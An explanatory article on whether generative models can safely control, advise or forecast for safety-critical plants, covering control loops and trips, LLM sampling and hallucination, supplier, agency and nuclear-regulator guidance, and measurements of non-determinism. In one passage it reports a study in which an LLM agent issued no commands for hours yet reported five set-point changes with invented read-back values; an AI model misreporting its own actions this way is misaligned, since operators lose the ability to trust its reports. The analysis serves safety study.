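# Can generative AI control safety-critical systems, or only forecast and advise?

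## Where a generative model could sit in a control system

A generative model is a machine-learning model that produces text, numbers, trajectories or scenarios by drawing from a learned probability distribution. The best-known kind is the large language model (LLM), which powers chatbots. A control system consists of the sensors, computers, valves and switches that keep a power station, a chemical plant or a water network within its limits. Engineers have begun to combine the two, and in 2026 LLMs changed settings on a working air-handling plant. Government agencies advise against letting such models make safety decisions. Some engineers would use them only to supply forecasts to conventional controllers, while others already let them issue commands. These groups often have different parts of the control system in mind. The model's place in the system determines how quickly a wrong output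 could have physical effects and what else could prevent them.

### A water tank, its control loop and its trip

In a simple example, a town draws 20 litres of water a second from a tank 5 metres tall with a floor of 10 square metres. The inlet valve lets in 50 litres a second when fully open. A sensor measures the water level, and a controller compares the reading with the target level, or set point, of 3 metres and moves the valve. This repeating cycle is called a control loop. NIST, the US standards institute, lists the same parts in its 2023 guide to securing industrial equipment: sensors, a controller that uses an algorithm and set points, and actuators such as valves, breakers and motors that act on the process.

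A simple rule for the tank's controller would be:

valve opening = 40% + 40% × (set point − level, in metres)

When the tank level is 3 metres, the valve is 40% open and lets in as much water as the town uses. At 2.5 metres, it opens to 60% and the tank refills. The controller multiplies the drop in level by its gain to determine how much further to open the valve. An engineer can retune the gain, and an operator can type in a new set point. Control loops can also be nested, so that one loop supplies another's set point. NIST gives their cycle times as ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

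All of this is control for performance, which keeps the water at the level the operator wants. Suppose the level sensor sticks at 2.5 metres. The controller follows its rule correctly and holds the valve at 60%. Thirty litres a second flow in and twenty flow out, so the real level rises 6 centimetres a minute and the tank overflows after about 42 minutes. Nothing in the loop can detect the fault, because every part of it depends on the same bad reading.

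For this reason the tank also has a high-level trip, a separate switch at 4.5 metres that shuts a second valve on the inlet pipe. The trip is a safety function, an action that exists to prevent or limit harm. It has its own sensor, logic and valve, and it does not act during normal operation.

*Buncefield*, a report by British regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority) on the 2005 explosion at a fuel depot north of London, describes a petrol tank with the same two layers as the water tank. At 03:05 the gauge reading went flat while the tank kept filling. The control-room alarms depended on that reading, so none sounded. The independent high-level switch should then have closed the pipeline valves, but it was inoperable because the maintenance contractor had left off the padlock that held its test lever in place, mistaking it for an anti-tamper device. Petrol was spilling from the roof by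 05:37. The vapour exploded just after 06:01 and injured more than 40 people.

At Buncefield the second layer of protection was independent but did not work. *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023), a notice from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a case where the protection was not independent. The overfill protection on a unit that recovers petrol vapour at fuel terminals ran on the ordinary control system. When that system failed, the overfill protection failed too, the valves stayed open, and petrol came out of the air stack. The over-temperature protection and the emergency shutdown relied on the same control system.

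The standards and British policy both separate safety systems from control systems. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, requires the safety system to be separate and independent unless the control system itself meets the standard. In its fuel storage policy, UKOPA (2025), the British pipeline operators' association, calls for overfill prevention that is physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. NIST notes that some newer products combine control and safety functions, though the safety part must still satisfy IEC 61511. The aim in either case is to avoid a single fault that both creates a danger and disables the protection against it.

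### How a generative model produces an output

Industrial plants used machine learning long before chatbots existed. These older models return a single classification or prediction, such as that a pump is worn or that demand at 8 a.m. will be 24 litres a second. They can be wrong, but once trained they normally give the same answer to the same input, and engineers can score their answers against what happened. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, places such predictive models mostly in the layers that run the plant and LLMs mostly in the business layers above them.

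An LLM works differently. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each possible next token it computes a score. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

Here *zᵢ* is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, in the loop that *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes. The temperature reshapes the distribution before the draw. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that randomness enters at the draw itself.

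Suppose an LLM is given the tank's readings and must answer with a valve opening. Only four answers have more than a negligible probability, and the invented figures below show how sampling temperature changes those probabilities.

| Temperature | 40% open | 45% open | 50% open | 90% open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

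With one query a minute, the bad answer of 90% turns up about three times an hour at temperature 1 and about once in three hours at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the procedure becomes greedy, always taking the top-ranked token, though in practice some variation can remain even at zero. Designers can also exclude unlikely tokens before the draw, for instance by keeping only the few most probable ones.

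None of this improves the model's ranking of answers. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that temperature changes how answers are sampled from the distribution but not what the model has learned. If 90% were the top-ranked answer, greedy decoding would return it every time. The output would be perfectly repeatable, but repeating that error would be worse for the tank than making it occasionally.

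Other generative models generate whole trajectories. A diffusion model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into, for example, a path for a robot arm or a day of water demand, so different noise gives a different result. This can help with forecasting because fifty sampled days of demand show a range of outcomes that a single prediction does not. For control, a common method is to sample many candidate plans, score them and carry out the first action of the best one. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) points out that a high-scoring plan may begin with a step the machine cannot execute, because the score measures how desirable the plan is over the long run.

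Hallucination is a separate problem from variation. A hallucination is a plausible output that is false or unsupported by the input, and its form depends on the kind of output. In text, it might be a statement that a pump stopped at 04:10 when the log contains no such event. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of LLM agents in industrial workflows, includes a category for hallucinations in which a step refers to an entity, observation or earlier result that appears nowhere in the record.

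Hallucination is harder to distinguish from ordinary error when the output is a number. A reported level of 3.1 metres that no sensor measured is clearly a fabrication, but a demand forecast of 24 litres a second when demand turns out to be 20 is ordinary forecast error, and calling it hallucination adds little. Planned actions can be checked against physical constraints. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) counts a sampled action as a hallucination if it violates those constraints in the current state, and defines the hallucination rate as the probability that a randomly sampled action does so. Models that predict future states can hallucinate too, and *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) gives the example of a ball in the video game Pong that teleports back into play after a score. On the tank, the equivalent would be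 a forecast in which the level falls while more water enters than leaves.

### Five positions, from forecast to trip

In the arrangement furthest from the valve, the model forecasts the town's demand for the next day, and a conventional scheduler uses the forecast to choose the tank's set point hour by hour. If the model predicts a morning peak that doesn't happen, the scheduler fills the tank early, perhaps to 3.8 metres. The error takes hours to matter, the level controller still works from the measured level, and a fixed upper limit in the scheduler keeps the set point well below the high-level trip. Failing to predict a real peak is worse. If demand jumps to 70 litres a second, a tank at 3 metres runs dry in 25 minutes even with the inlet wide open, and the high-level trip can't prevent that. A minimum reserve would help, as would a second forecast from a simpler method.

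The model can instead advise a person. It reads the alarms and recommends opening the inlet to 70%, and an operator, acting as the command broker, decides whether to do it. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) suggests that LLM agents might begin as non-critical advisers before getting authority over a closed loop. A wrong recommendation reaches the valve only if the operator accepts it, which could take seconds or many minutes. The operator can reject it, and the trip is the backup if they don't.

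This check works only if the operator has information from a source other than the model. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) ran LLM agents on a real plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. In one run, an agent issued no commands for over three hours but reported five set-point changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. The agents had direct write access, so the study did not test advice. But an operator who relied on such reports without looking at the plant's own display would have had nothing to check them against.

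The model can also change a set point or a controller parameter and leave the valve to the ordinary loop. If it sets the level to 5 metres instead of 3, the controller opens the valve fully, then eases it back as the level rises, and the water reaches the trip after about 12 minutes. A range check that rejects any set point above 4 metres would block the change immediately. A bad gain is harder to spot because the number looks harmless by itself. If the gain's sign were reversed, the controller would open the valve further as the tank filled.

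Much depends on whether the LLM changes a controller's settings before or during operation. In *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) distinguish offline from online tuning. In offline tuning, the LLM proposes parameters and a person or a simulation tests them first, while in online tuning it adjusts a running controller. In their offline example, an LLM had to keep overshoot, the amount by which the output passes its target, below 20%. Its settings gave roughly 20% in simulation, which is borderline, but an engineer would have time to notice this before using them.

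Several research groups have put the model in the set-point position. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, places an LLM above the controllers of a simulated chemical plant. The controllers act every 36 seconds, while the LLM decides at most once every 15 minutes and cannot write to a valve. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, lets an LLM write set points to a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Rosenthal warns that a pair of set points can look reasonable but prove unsafe a few cycles later. A range check alone would miss this error.

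The effects were slow on the Korean plant. The dew point reached its target band 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command, and the chamber temperature took about an hour when it reached its target at all. A layer of fixed rules refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it, which is better evidence that the rules worked than that the agents were dangerous. Fifteen of the refused commands were for set points outside the run's permitted list, which Joo and Kim had deliberately not shown to the agents, and most of those 15 were for a set point that the plant's own documentation recommends adjusting.

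When the model commands the actuator, its output sets the valve position, and an error reaches the plant on the next cycle. Nosrati and colleagues describe a design in which the LLM proposes several sequences of actions, a simulation scores each one, and the best-scoring sequence goes to the equipment. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that generate commands for a modular production system as events occur. A person is usually too slow to intervene, so the remaining protections are the valve's mechanical limits, the trip, and, if there is one, a safety filter between the model and the valve.

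The danger of a stray draw depends on the process. One draw of 90%, corrected a minute later, adds 15 centimetres of water to the tank, which hardly matters. A model that keeps setting the valve fully open raises the water from 3 metres to the trip level in a little over 8 minutes. So in a slow process like this one, randomness is probably less dangerous than a repeated wrong answer. In a process that can leave its safe range within one or two cycles, a single stray draw can do harm before it is corrected.

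Finally, the model could be the protection function, replacing the high-level switch and deciding when to shut the inlet. It could trip without cause, which cuts off the tank's supply at once, or fail to trip when it should. If it fails to trip at 4.5 metres with the valve fully open, the tank overflows in under three minutes, and only a drain or a retaining wall is left to limit the damage. An inability to trip can also go unnoticed for years, because the water seldom gets that high. If the same model both ran the valve and guarded against overfilling, the plant would have the same fault as the vapour recovery unit, because one wrong estimate of the level could open the valve and suppress the trip.

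These positions differ in how fast an error arrives and in what can catch it. They are not ordered by severity of harm, since a bad forecast for a national grid could do more damage than a bad valve command on one tank. Evidence from one position also doesn't transfer easily to another. For example, a good record of predicting demand is weak evidence that a model would shut the inlet on the rare occasion it had to. The question is which of these positions a generative model can safely hold in a system where failure injures people, and what assurance would justify moving it from forecasting towards control of the valve, or even of the trip.

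## What the guidance says and the reasons it gives

Between September 2024 and May 2026, equipment suppliers, cybersecurity agencies, nuclear regulators and two academic safety specialists published views on what generative models should be allowed to do in safety-critical systems. None of them tested a model in a control system for these publications, so the guidance is expert judgement and is only as strong as the reasons given for it. Nearly all of them would keep generative models from making safety decisions alone today, but they disagree about why. The reason affects what would have to change before a model could make those decisions. For example, an engineer can remove most of a model's randomness without removing any of its hallucinations.

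### The suppliers' bright line

The most detailed rule comes from the companies that sell control systems. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, a briefing that the International Society of Automation (ISA) published in April 2025, sets out the criteria of a working group with members from ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and other firms. The group supported research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid. The briefing is not an official ISA position. The suppliers want regulators to adopt the criteria, partly because companies hesitate to invest while the rules are unclear.

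The criteria depend on how critical the controlled system is and on which kind of AI would control it.

| Criticality of the controlled system | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest: extreme consequences, as with a reactor's safety-related systems or grid systems whose failure could start a cascading blackout | May guide the operator and answer questions, but takes no autonomous action | May take control in a closed loop in place of the operator, including in advanced safety systems |
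| Middle: moderate consequences | May recommend specific actions, and a human decides which to carry out | May recommend actions and carry them out itself |
| Lowest: systems with little bearing on nuclear safety or grid reliability | May work as a virtual assistant and take limited actions by itself | May act with full autonomy |

The "bright line" runs between the highest and middle levels, and the suppliers would accept no fully autonomous generative AI beyond it. Its position is odd, because a human makes the decision on both sides. In practice, the assistant is first allowed to act by itself one level further down.

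Other passages in *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* are hard to reconcile with the table. One describes the bright line as the boundary between deterministic and non-deterministic technology, which would separate the table's columns instead of its rows. Another recommends that regulators restrict any AI that "supports or controls" a safety-related nuclear application. Read literally, this recommendation covers both the advisory assistant and the self-acting machine learning that the table permits. A regulator who wanted to copy the criteria would first have to choose between these versions.

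The human in the table is the command broker. A footnote defines this as an operator who chooses a course of action based on process observables, meaning what the plant itself shows. The suppliers' example is the shift technical advisor, a qualified senior reactor operator who supports the control room. A generative tool could monitor the reactor's safety parameters and suggest an acceptable operating envelope during an accident. The suppliers think present models could do this well, but they would not let the tool take any automatic actions.

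The suppliers base the difference between the columns on determinism. A generative model can act differently from one cycle to the next even when its inputs are the same or similar, and the table's entry reads "Indeterministic: Formal methods do not apply." Formal methods prove mathematically that software meets its specification on every possible input. The suppliers call other machine learning deterministic and therefore testable.

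### What CISA and its partners rule out

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies wrote that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The statement appears in the reliability row of a table of risks, where the agencies give as reasons that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can hallucinate, which would give operators false information. The agencies mention randomness when they explain how LLMs work, but they don't give it as a reason.

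An LLM that only advises is also dangerous if its hallucinations mislead operators, but the agencies' sentence about hallucination covers only an LLM that decides. To guard against bad advice, the agencies suggest training operators to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is invalid.

The prohibition is also narrow, because CISA and its partners use "safety" to mean functional safety, the prevention of physical harm by equipment. That plainly includes the tank's high-level trip, but it doesn't obviously include moving the set point from 3 metres to 3.2. For control in general, the agencies advise operators to "limit" what AI does without a human in the loop, citing safety and the delay that a model may add. They warn that problems can escalate before an operator notices them. Where AI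 actively updates control logic, they want a person to be able to step in at points defined by safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state. They also want a fallback to conventional automation or manual control when the AI's outputs fall below set standards. The agencies would have no reason to give this advice if they had ruled out active control altogether, and the whole document is voluntary.

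The agencies are likewise describing typical use when they place LLMs in business networks. One level down, in the systems that supervise a whole site, they list AI that recommends actions to operators, and they don't exclude LLMs from that role. For local controllers, they describe small predictive models that help keep equipment in a known safe state. Their advice on networks would constrain an LLM more. They prefer designs that push data out of the plant and give the AI no standing access back in. An LLM could still forecast and advise under such a design, but it would need a path into the plant to write set points.

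Neither document has a clear rule for the arrangement that gives the model the least direct control, in which a conventional scheduler acts on the model's forecast. The model itself takes no action, but the scheduler acts without a command broker's approval. The suppliers' table covers assistants and controllers but not this arrangement, even though their briefing includes an invented incident in which a wrong machine-learning forecast leads to an overloaded feeder. The two documents most directly relevant to operators therefore offer them little help with using generative forecasts.

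### Hallucination as grounds for a moratorium

Mary Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, calls for a ban on generative AI that controls, directs, guides or governs any weapon. The ban would last until researchers can model and predict hallucinations. Her position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025), extends the argument to every safety-critical system, which she defines as any system that could directly or indirectly injure or kill someone. She considers generative AI unready even as an assistive tool in weapons, so she would rule out the advisory role that the suppliers allow at their highest level.

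She begins with the kinds of reasoning that a control task needs. Keeping a drone level is a skill, and staying inside an assigned area means following a rule. When no rule fits, the controller needs knowledge, and in the most uncertain situations it needs expertise. Her example is an American MQ-9 drone lost in 2023 after a Russian jet dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for this, and time delays kept its remote crew from intervening.

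Conventional automation already handles skill-based and rule-based tasks well, so generative models are attractive because they might handle situations the rules don't cover. Cummings argues that they are least dependable in those situations, because they do worse on cases unlike their training data and their hallucinations add to the existing uncertainty. The same concern applies to process plants. The simple controller on the water tank is sufficient in normal operation. Engineers such as Alhazmi turn to LLMs for abnormal situations, where there are the fewest examples to learn from or test on.

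Cummings also rejects human supervision as a remedy when generative AI is used in weapons. Under time pressure, a stream of false information can overload operators, who may then accept whatever the machine recommends. Experiments on human overseers are directly relevant to this claim. She cites earlier work on it but does not test it on generative models.

Much of her evidence about the models is old. She reports that GPT-4, released in 2023, planned successfully in roughly 12% of attempts without significant human help and had an estimated hallucination rate of 28.6% in scientific writing. In another study she cites, an LLM hallucinated in 27.6% of news summaries even when given source material. Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, describes the ChatGPT of 2022 as far less capable than the version current in May 2026. GPT-4's rates are therefore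 weak evidence of how often a current model would err.

The demand for predictability doesn't depend on those rates, however. If a model invented readings only when a sensor dropped out, the plant could switch to its fallback controller whenever one did. Cummings similarly suggests that brighter headlights might help self-driving cars if shadows in tunnels made hallucinations more likely. No such remedy is available for a model that errs once in a thousand decisions without any known pattern, and at one decision a minute it would err more than once a day.

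Still, requiring individual hallucinations to be predictable may be too strict. Engineers can't predict when a particular relay will fail either. They estimate how often relays fail, install a second one and design the circuit so that most failures leave the plant safe. This approach is harder to extend to LLMs because two copies of the same model may make the same mistake on the same input, so a second copy adds much less protection than a second relay. A plant needs either a credible limit on how often the model fails in the conditions of use, or a barrier that doesn't share the model's weaknesses.

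Cummings also gives too little support for extending her argument from weapons to all safety-critical systems. A weapon operator may have seconds to decide and face an enemy trying to deceive them. A chemical plant can usually be put into a safe state, and the operator of the water tank has many minutes to decide. Her objection to human supervision is therefore weaker for slow processes, but it still largely applies to a power grid or an aircraft, where events can move quickly and shutting down may itself cause harm.

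Cummings sets two conditions for moving on. One is a well-funded national programme to predict when hallucinations will occur and how large the errors will be. The other is a new science of testing and certification, with physical test ranges where systems can meet rare situations under controlled conditions. The test ranges address an objection she takes seriously, that a ban on all real-world exposure would also prevent developers from learning what might allow the ban to be lifted. Developers learned how often cars brake for objects that aren't there, known as phantom braking, only after they collected data on real roads. She thinks simulation alone probably can't bring these systems to maturity.

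Alexander, who works on safety-critical systems at the University of York, is less absolute. He writes that using generative AI to choose treatment actions in healthcare, or to turn spoken instructions into a car's movements, "could be extremely dangerous", because it offers almost none of the guarantees that developers of safety-critical software have come to depend on. Before anyone builds such systems, he wants laboratory research, standards agreed across industries and safety analyses designed for this technology. He expects there to be a road to such systems, but writes that it "will be, and should be, long".

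Alexander also sees a risk in using generative models outside the control loop, where engineers could ask one to list a plant's hazards or draft its assurance case. He argues that this work is valuable mostly for what engineers learn about the system while doing it, and that nobody can tell from the finished document whether they learned anything. An LLM might produce a tidy hazard list for the water tank that omits a stuck level sensor. If nobody noticed the omission, the tank might never get its high-level trip, leaving the plant less protected even though the model never controlled it.

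### The nuclear regulators look at the surrounding system

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in 2024. The paper describes principles for developers and operators, and carries a disclaimer that these are neither requirements nor guidance. It classifies uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has.

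When failure could seriously affect safety, the main distinction is whether people have time to check an AI's output before anything acts on it. They have time when a model helps to design or maintain a safety system, though an error they miss could be serious. There may be no time to check the output of an AI-optimised control or protection algorithm, in which case either the AI has to work properly or more robust components have to contain its failures.

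CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give an example of how an AI system with a modest role can still affect safety. The system analyses maintenance records for a reactor's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more unnecessary trips, which cause the reactor to trip and its protection system to respond more often than it should have to, even though the AI never acts on that system directly. In their example of a removable hazard, by contrast, a robot that replaces people at a glove box, the sealed cabinet in which workers handle radioactive material, might spare the workers a radiation dose while posing a negligible risk of damaging the containment.

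The guidance relies on safeguards outside the AI model for two reasons. It says that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, which makes it hard to trust one to perform a function with any given level of integrity. It also says that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance. It therefore recommends using conventional systems to limit the AI's inputs and outputs. If every output that can get through is safe, trust can rest on the surrounding architecture. The guidance also advises using the simplest suitable technology, which will sometimes mean no AI at all, and says that some uses are likely to be very hard to justify because the consequences of failure would be too severe.

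These doubts apply to AI in general, including the non-generative neural networks that the suppliers would allow to act alone. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC define AI as technology that learns from data and make no exception for models with repeatable outputs. Under the suppliers' table, machine learning could take over from the operator in systems that the NRC classes as safety-related. Seven months before ISA published that table, the NRC had co-signed a paper that found no way to quantify the reliability of such a component.

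### Whether determinism belongs at the boundary

The suppliers use "deterministic" in two senses. For AI, they mean that the same input gives the same output, while for nuclear software they mean that engineers can establish everything the software will do. Repeatability doesn't guarantee that engineers can do this. A safety circuit with ten on-off inputs has 1,024 possible combinations, and a technician can test them all. If the inputs are instead ten digital sensors that each report one of 4,096 values, there are about 10³⁶ combinations, too many to test. A repeatable program has advantages over a model that draws its answers at random, because each combination needs only one test and any failure will recur when an engineer looks for its cause. But repeatability alone doesn't show what the program will do in untested cases.

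*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* illustrates the difference with the history of American nuclear plants. In the 1990s, the plants ran some safety-related controls on printed circuit boards that could shut down a reactor from full power without an operator. Rigorous testing established how the boards' logic behaved. By the early 2010s, the plants had replaced those boards with small industrial computers. Some engineers consider 20,000 lines of code the upper limit for formal methods, and the computers' software was well over that. Many applications to the NRC therefore discussed substituting performance testing for the full deterministic assessment, and the NRC approved the upgrades.

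So nuclear plants have used safety software without a formal proof. That weakens the argument that generative AI must stay out because formal methods don't apply to it, but it doesn't show that testing would be enough for an LLM. People wrote the nuclear software to a specification and could inspect it line by line, and a failure would normally repeat under the same conditions. An LLM has billions of learned parameters and no comparable specification of the right answer to each input. The briefing doesn't name a plant, application or device, so a reader can't find out how much testing the NRC accepted or what other evidence accompanied it.

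More importantly, *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* first describes the replacement computers as software running safety algorithms, then calls them "machine-learning sensor networks" that can trip a plant by themselves. Nothing in its account suggests that the approved software was trained on data. If it was ordinary programmed software, the precedent doesn't support using machine learning in safety functions. This is the weakest part of the suppliers' case because it concerns the most permissive entry in their table.

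The suppliers also report that machine-learning systems can keep learning as they run. A pump controller that updates itself every night may respond differently to the same reading on Monday and Tuesday. A fixed network without a random draw normally repeats its answers, although Cummings writes that all neural networks give different outputs every time they run. Repeatability depends on how engineers configure and run a model, so it doesn't clearly distinguish generative AI from other systems.

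Randomness doesn't rule out formal methods either. Computer scientists regularly prove that a program has some property even though its steps may happen in an unpredictable order, by showing that the property holds in every order. A proof that the water tank's range check rejects every set point above its limit would hold whatever number the LLM produced, at any sampling temperature. Proofs about the LLM itself fail because the model is so large and a correct answer has no exact definition. Large non-generative networks can have the same problems.

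Engineers have already built something like that check. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* reports that, for certain digital systems with extremely high stakes, they put industrial control devices too complex to verify under the protection of a simple logic device that they could test completely. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend something close to this. It is a better precedent for generative AI than the software approvals, because nobody had to trust the complex devices. It works only if the simple device can recognise danger in time, which is easier for a single water level than for the pairs of set points that Rosenthal warns about.

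A rule based on these arguments would restrict models according to the available assurance rather than their type. A small, fixed network with thorough evidence might be allowed to act in a limited role, while a large one that keeps retraining might not. A generative model might be allowed to adjust set points within limits enforced by a separate device, but not to replace that device. The suppliers' rule is much easier to apply and would immediately block some dangerous products. However, it gives vendors an incentive to make an LLM almost perfectly repeatable and present it as deterministic, even though it would still hallucinate. CISA's objection would still apply to that product, so reliability is the sounder of the two grounds.

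### How much weight expert judgement can bear

Alexander's earlier work gives a reason for caution about all of these opinions, including his own. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) examined expert estimates in safety analysis and concluded that experts don't estimate risk more accurately than other people, and that methods of combining their estimates don't make the result more valid. The agreement between suppliers, agencies and academics is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. None of them puts a number on the danger, and their agreement would be weak evidence even if they all did. "Almost certainly" in CISA's sentence expresses how sure the agencies are of their advice, not how often an LLM would make an unsafe decision.

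Experts can better support other kinds of claim. They can identify a route to harm that others have missed, such as the turbine that trips too often because of a maintenance recommendation. They can also report what a profession can currently demonstrate, as the nuclear regulators did when they stated that no method exists to quantify an AI component's failure probability. A single accepted method would disprove that statement. Finally, experts can say who should carry the burden of proof. They can reasonably place it on those who want to move a model closer to a safety function, since the people living near the plant would suffer much of the harm from a mistake.

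That burden justifies withholding permission until there is evidence, but it doesn't show that a particular model in a particular position would be unsafe. Existing controls can fail too. At Buncefield the high-level switch failed because a padlock was missing, and people run control rooms with faulty gauges and too many alarms. None of the guidance estimates how often the operators and devices now in these positions fail, so it gives no baseline for judging a generative model.

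## What measurements show about non-determinism and hallucination

Researchers have measured both the variation that worries the suppliers and the errors that worry CISA. They have traced most of the variation to its causes and can remove it with some loss of speed, but hallucination has proved much harder to remove.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Most commercial services don't always return the same text for the same prompt, even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the top-ranked token. The explanation starts with rounding. A computer keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of addition. If it kept three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again change nothing. Adding the two 4s together first would give 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.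 *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, demonstrates this at a computer's normal precision. Eight numbers that should sum to zero gave 102 different totals when the lab added them in random orders.

An LLM adds up thousands of products to compute each token's score. Most LLMs run on graphics processors (GPUs), where many cores share the additions, and the software divides the work according to how many requests it is processing together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When a request runs alone, two cores each add two of the numbers and then combine the subtotals, giving (a + b) + (c + d). When it runs alongside three other requests, a single core adds all four numbers in sequence. The two totals may differ in their last digits.

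Thinking Machines Lab identifies changing batch size as the main reason that LLM services give different outputs for the same prompt. A server groups requests from different users into batches, so the batch size depends on traffic that no single user can see. Repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gives identical results, which contradicts the common explanation that outputs vary because a GPU's cores finish their work in an unpredictable order.

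A difference in the last digits usually has no visible effect, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case at the 280th step of an answer, where one score moved from 24.625 to 24.5 and two tokens swapped ranks. The rest of the answer can then change, because the model chooses each new token based on the text so far. Traffic wasn't the cause, since the GPU was handling only one request at a time. A default routine in the GPU maker's software varied between runs, and the variation stopped when the researchers disabled it. A plant that ran an LLM on its own computer would avoid variation from traffic, the main cause, but would still need to check for other causes.

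The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab replaced the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

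Queens is part of New York City, so that difference was harmless. The variation matters more when the output is a command. Qi and colleagues report a test in which the model had to write a function call, the structured instruction an LLM uses to operate other software, for each of 188 queries. Changing the other requests in the batch changed the call for two of the 188 queries, or about 1%.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities instead of comparing finished text, running each prompt 50 times on four models and four types of GPU. Between runs, the probability moved by less than 0.01% for about 90% of the leading candidate tokens, and by as much as 5% for only about 1%. The large movements occurred in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. This follows from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. If rounding shifts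 one token's score by a small amount δ, its probability *p* changes by roughly *p*(1 − *p*)δ, which is a quarter of δ when *p* is 0.5 but only a hundredth when *p* is 0.99. Model size made little difference between 270 million and 12 billion parameters, the largest they tested.

Rounding therefore matters mostly when two options have nearly equal probabilities. In the earlier example at temperature 1, the LLM gave a probability of 0.60 to opening the tank's valve 40% and 0.05 to opening it 90%, and rounding wouldn't reverse that order. If the two probabilities were close enough for rounding to reverse them, the bigger problem would be that the model rated a dangerous valve position almost the same as a safe one.

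### The price of repeatability

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because a fixed order of addition prevents the software from dividing the work in the fastest way. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving LLMs, have adopted them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes SGLang's version.

Later designs leave the standard kernels mostly unchanged. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) generates text by the usual fast method, recomputes short stretches of it in fixed-size batches, and discards any tokens that don't match. BlockLock pads requests to a fixed width so that the protected request always goes through the same arithmetic. The reported overhead varies widely with the method and the workload.

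| Method | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | 42 seconds instead of 26 for the same 1,000 requests, after 55 seconds in an unoptimised version |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% more time on average (LMSYS), or 24–36% lower throughput (Gond and colleagues) |
| SGLang's deterministic mode when only one request in 11 needs repeatability | 56% lower throughput |
| LLM-42 in the same situation | Less than 3% lower throughput |
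| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | More than double the response time (Qi and colleagues) |
| BlockLock running in vLLM | 5.4–6.9% more response time |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open model, describes the overhead of the model's batch-invariant text generation as negligible. LMSYS still recommends SGLang's deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. That advice makes sense for a company serving thousands of users, but an LLM that adjusts one tank's valve once a minute could probably run at half speed without a noticeable effect.

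Engineers can make random sampling repeatable too. Computers draw "random" tokens with an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. SGLang lets users set a seed for each request. *The Token Not Taken* points out that a seed doesn't control the rest of the system. If the prompt includes the time or a live database record, the next run has a different input.

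A "deterministic" setting also needs checking on the model that will run. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared token scores bit by bit under different batch sizes and other server conditions. On a Llama model, three of the four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang produced identical scores every time. On Google's Gemma3-4B, all four produced mismatched scores in every category of test, although a mismatch doesn't necessarily change the chosen token. Qin and colleagues then built a serving engine with a machine-checked proof that its scheduling and memory management don't affect the scores. Its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

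Even a sound guarantee covers only one configuration. The guarantee from Zhao and colleagues does not cover changes in hardware, kernel version or number format. An operator who replaced a failed GPU with a newer model would have to treat the replacement as a change to the controller and repeat the tests.

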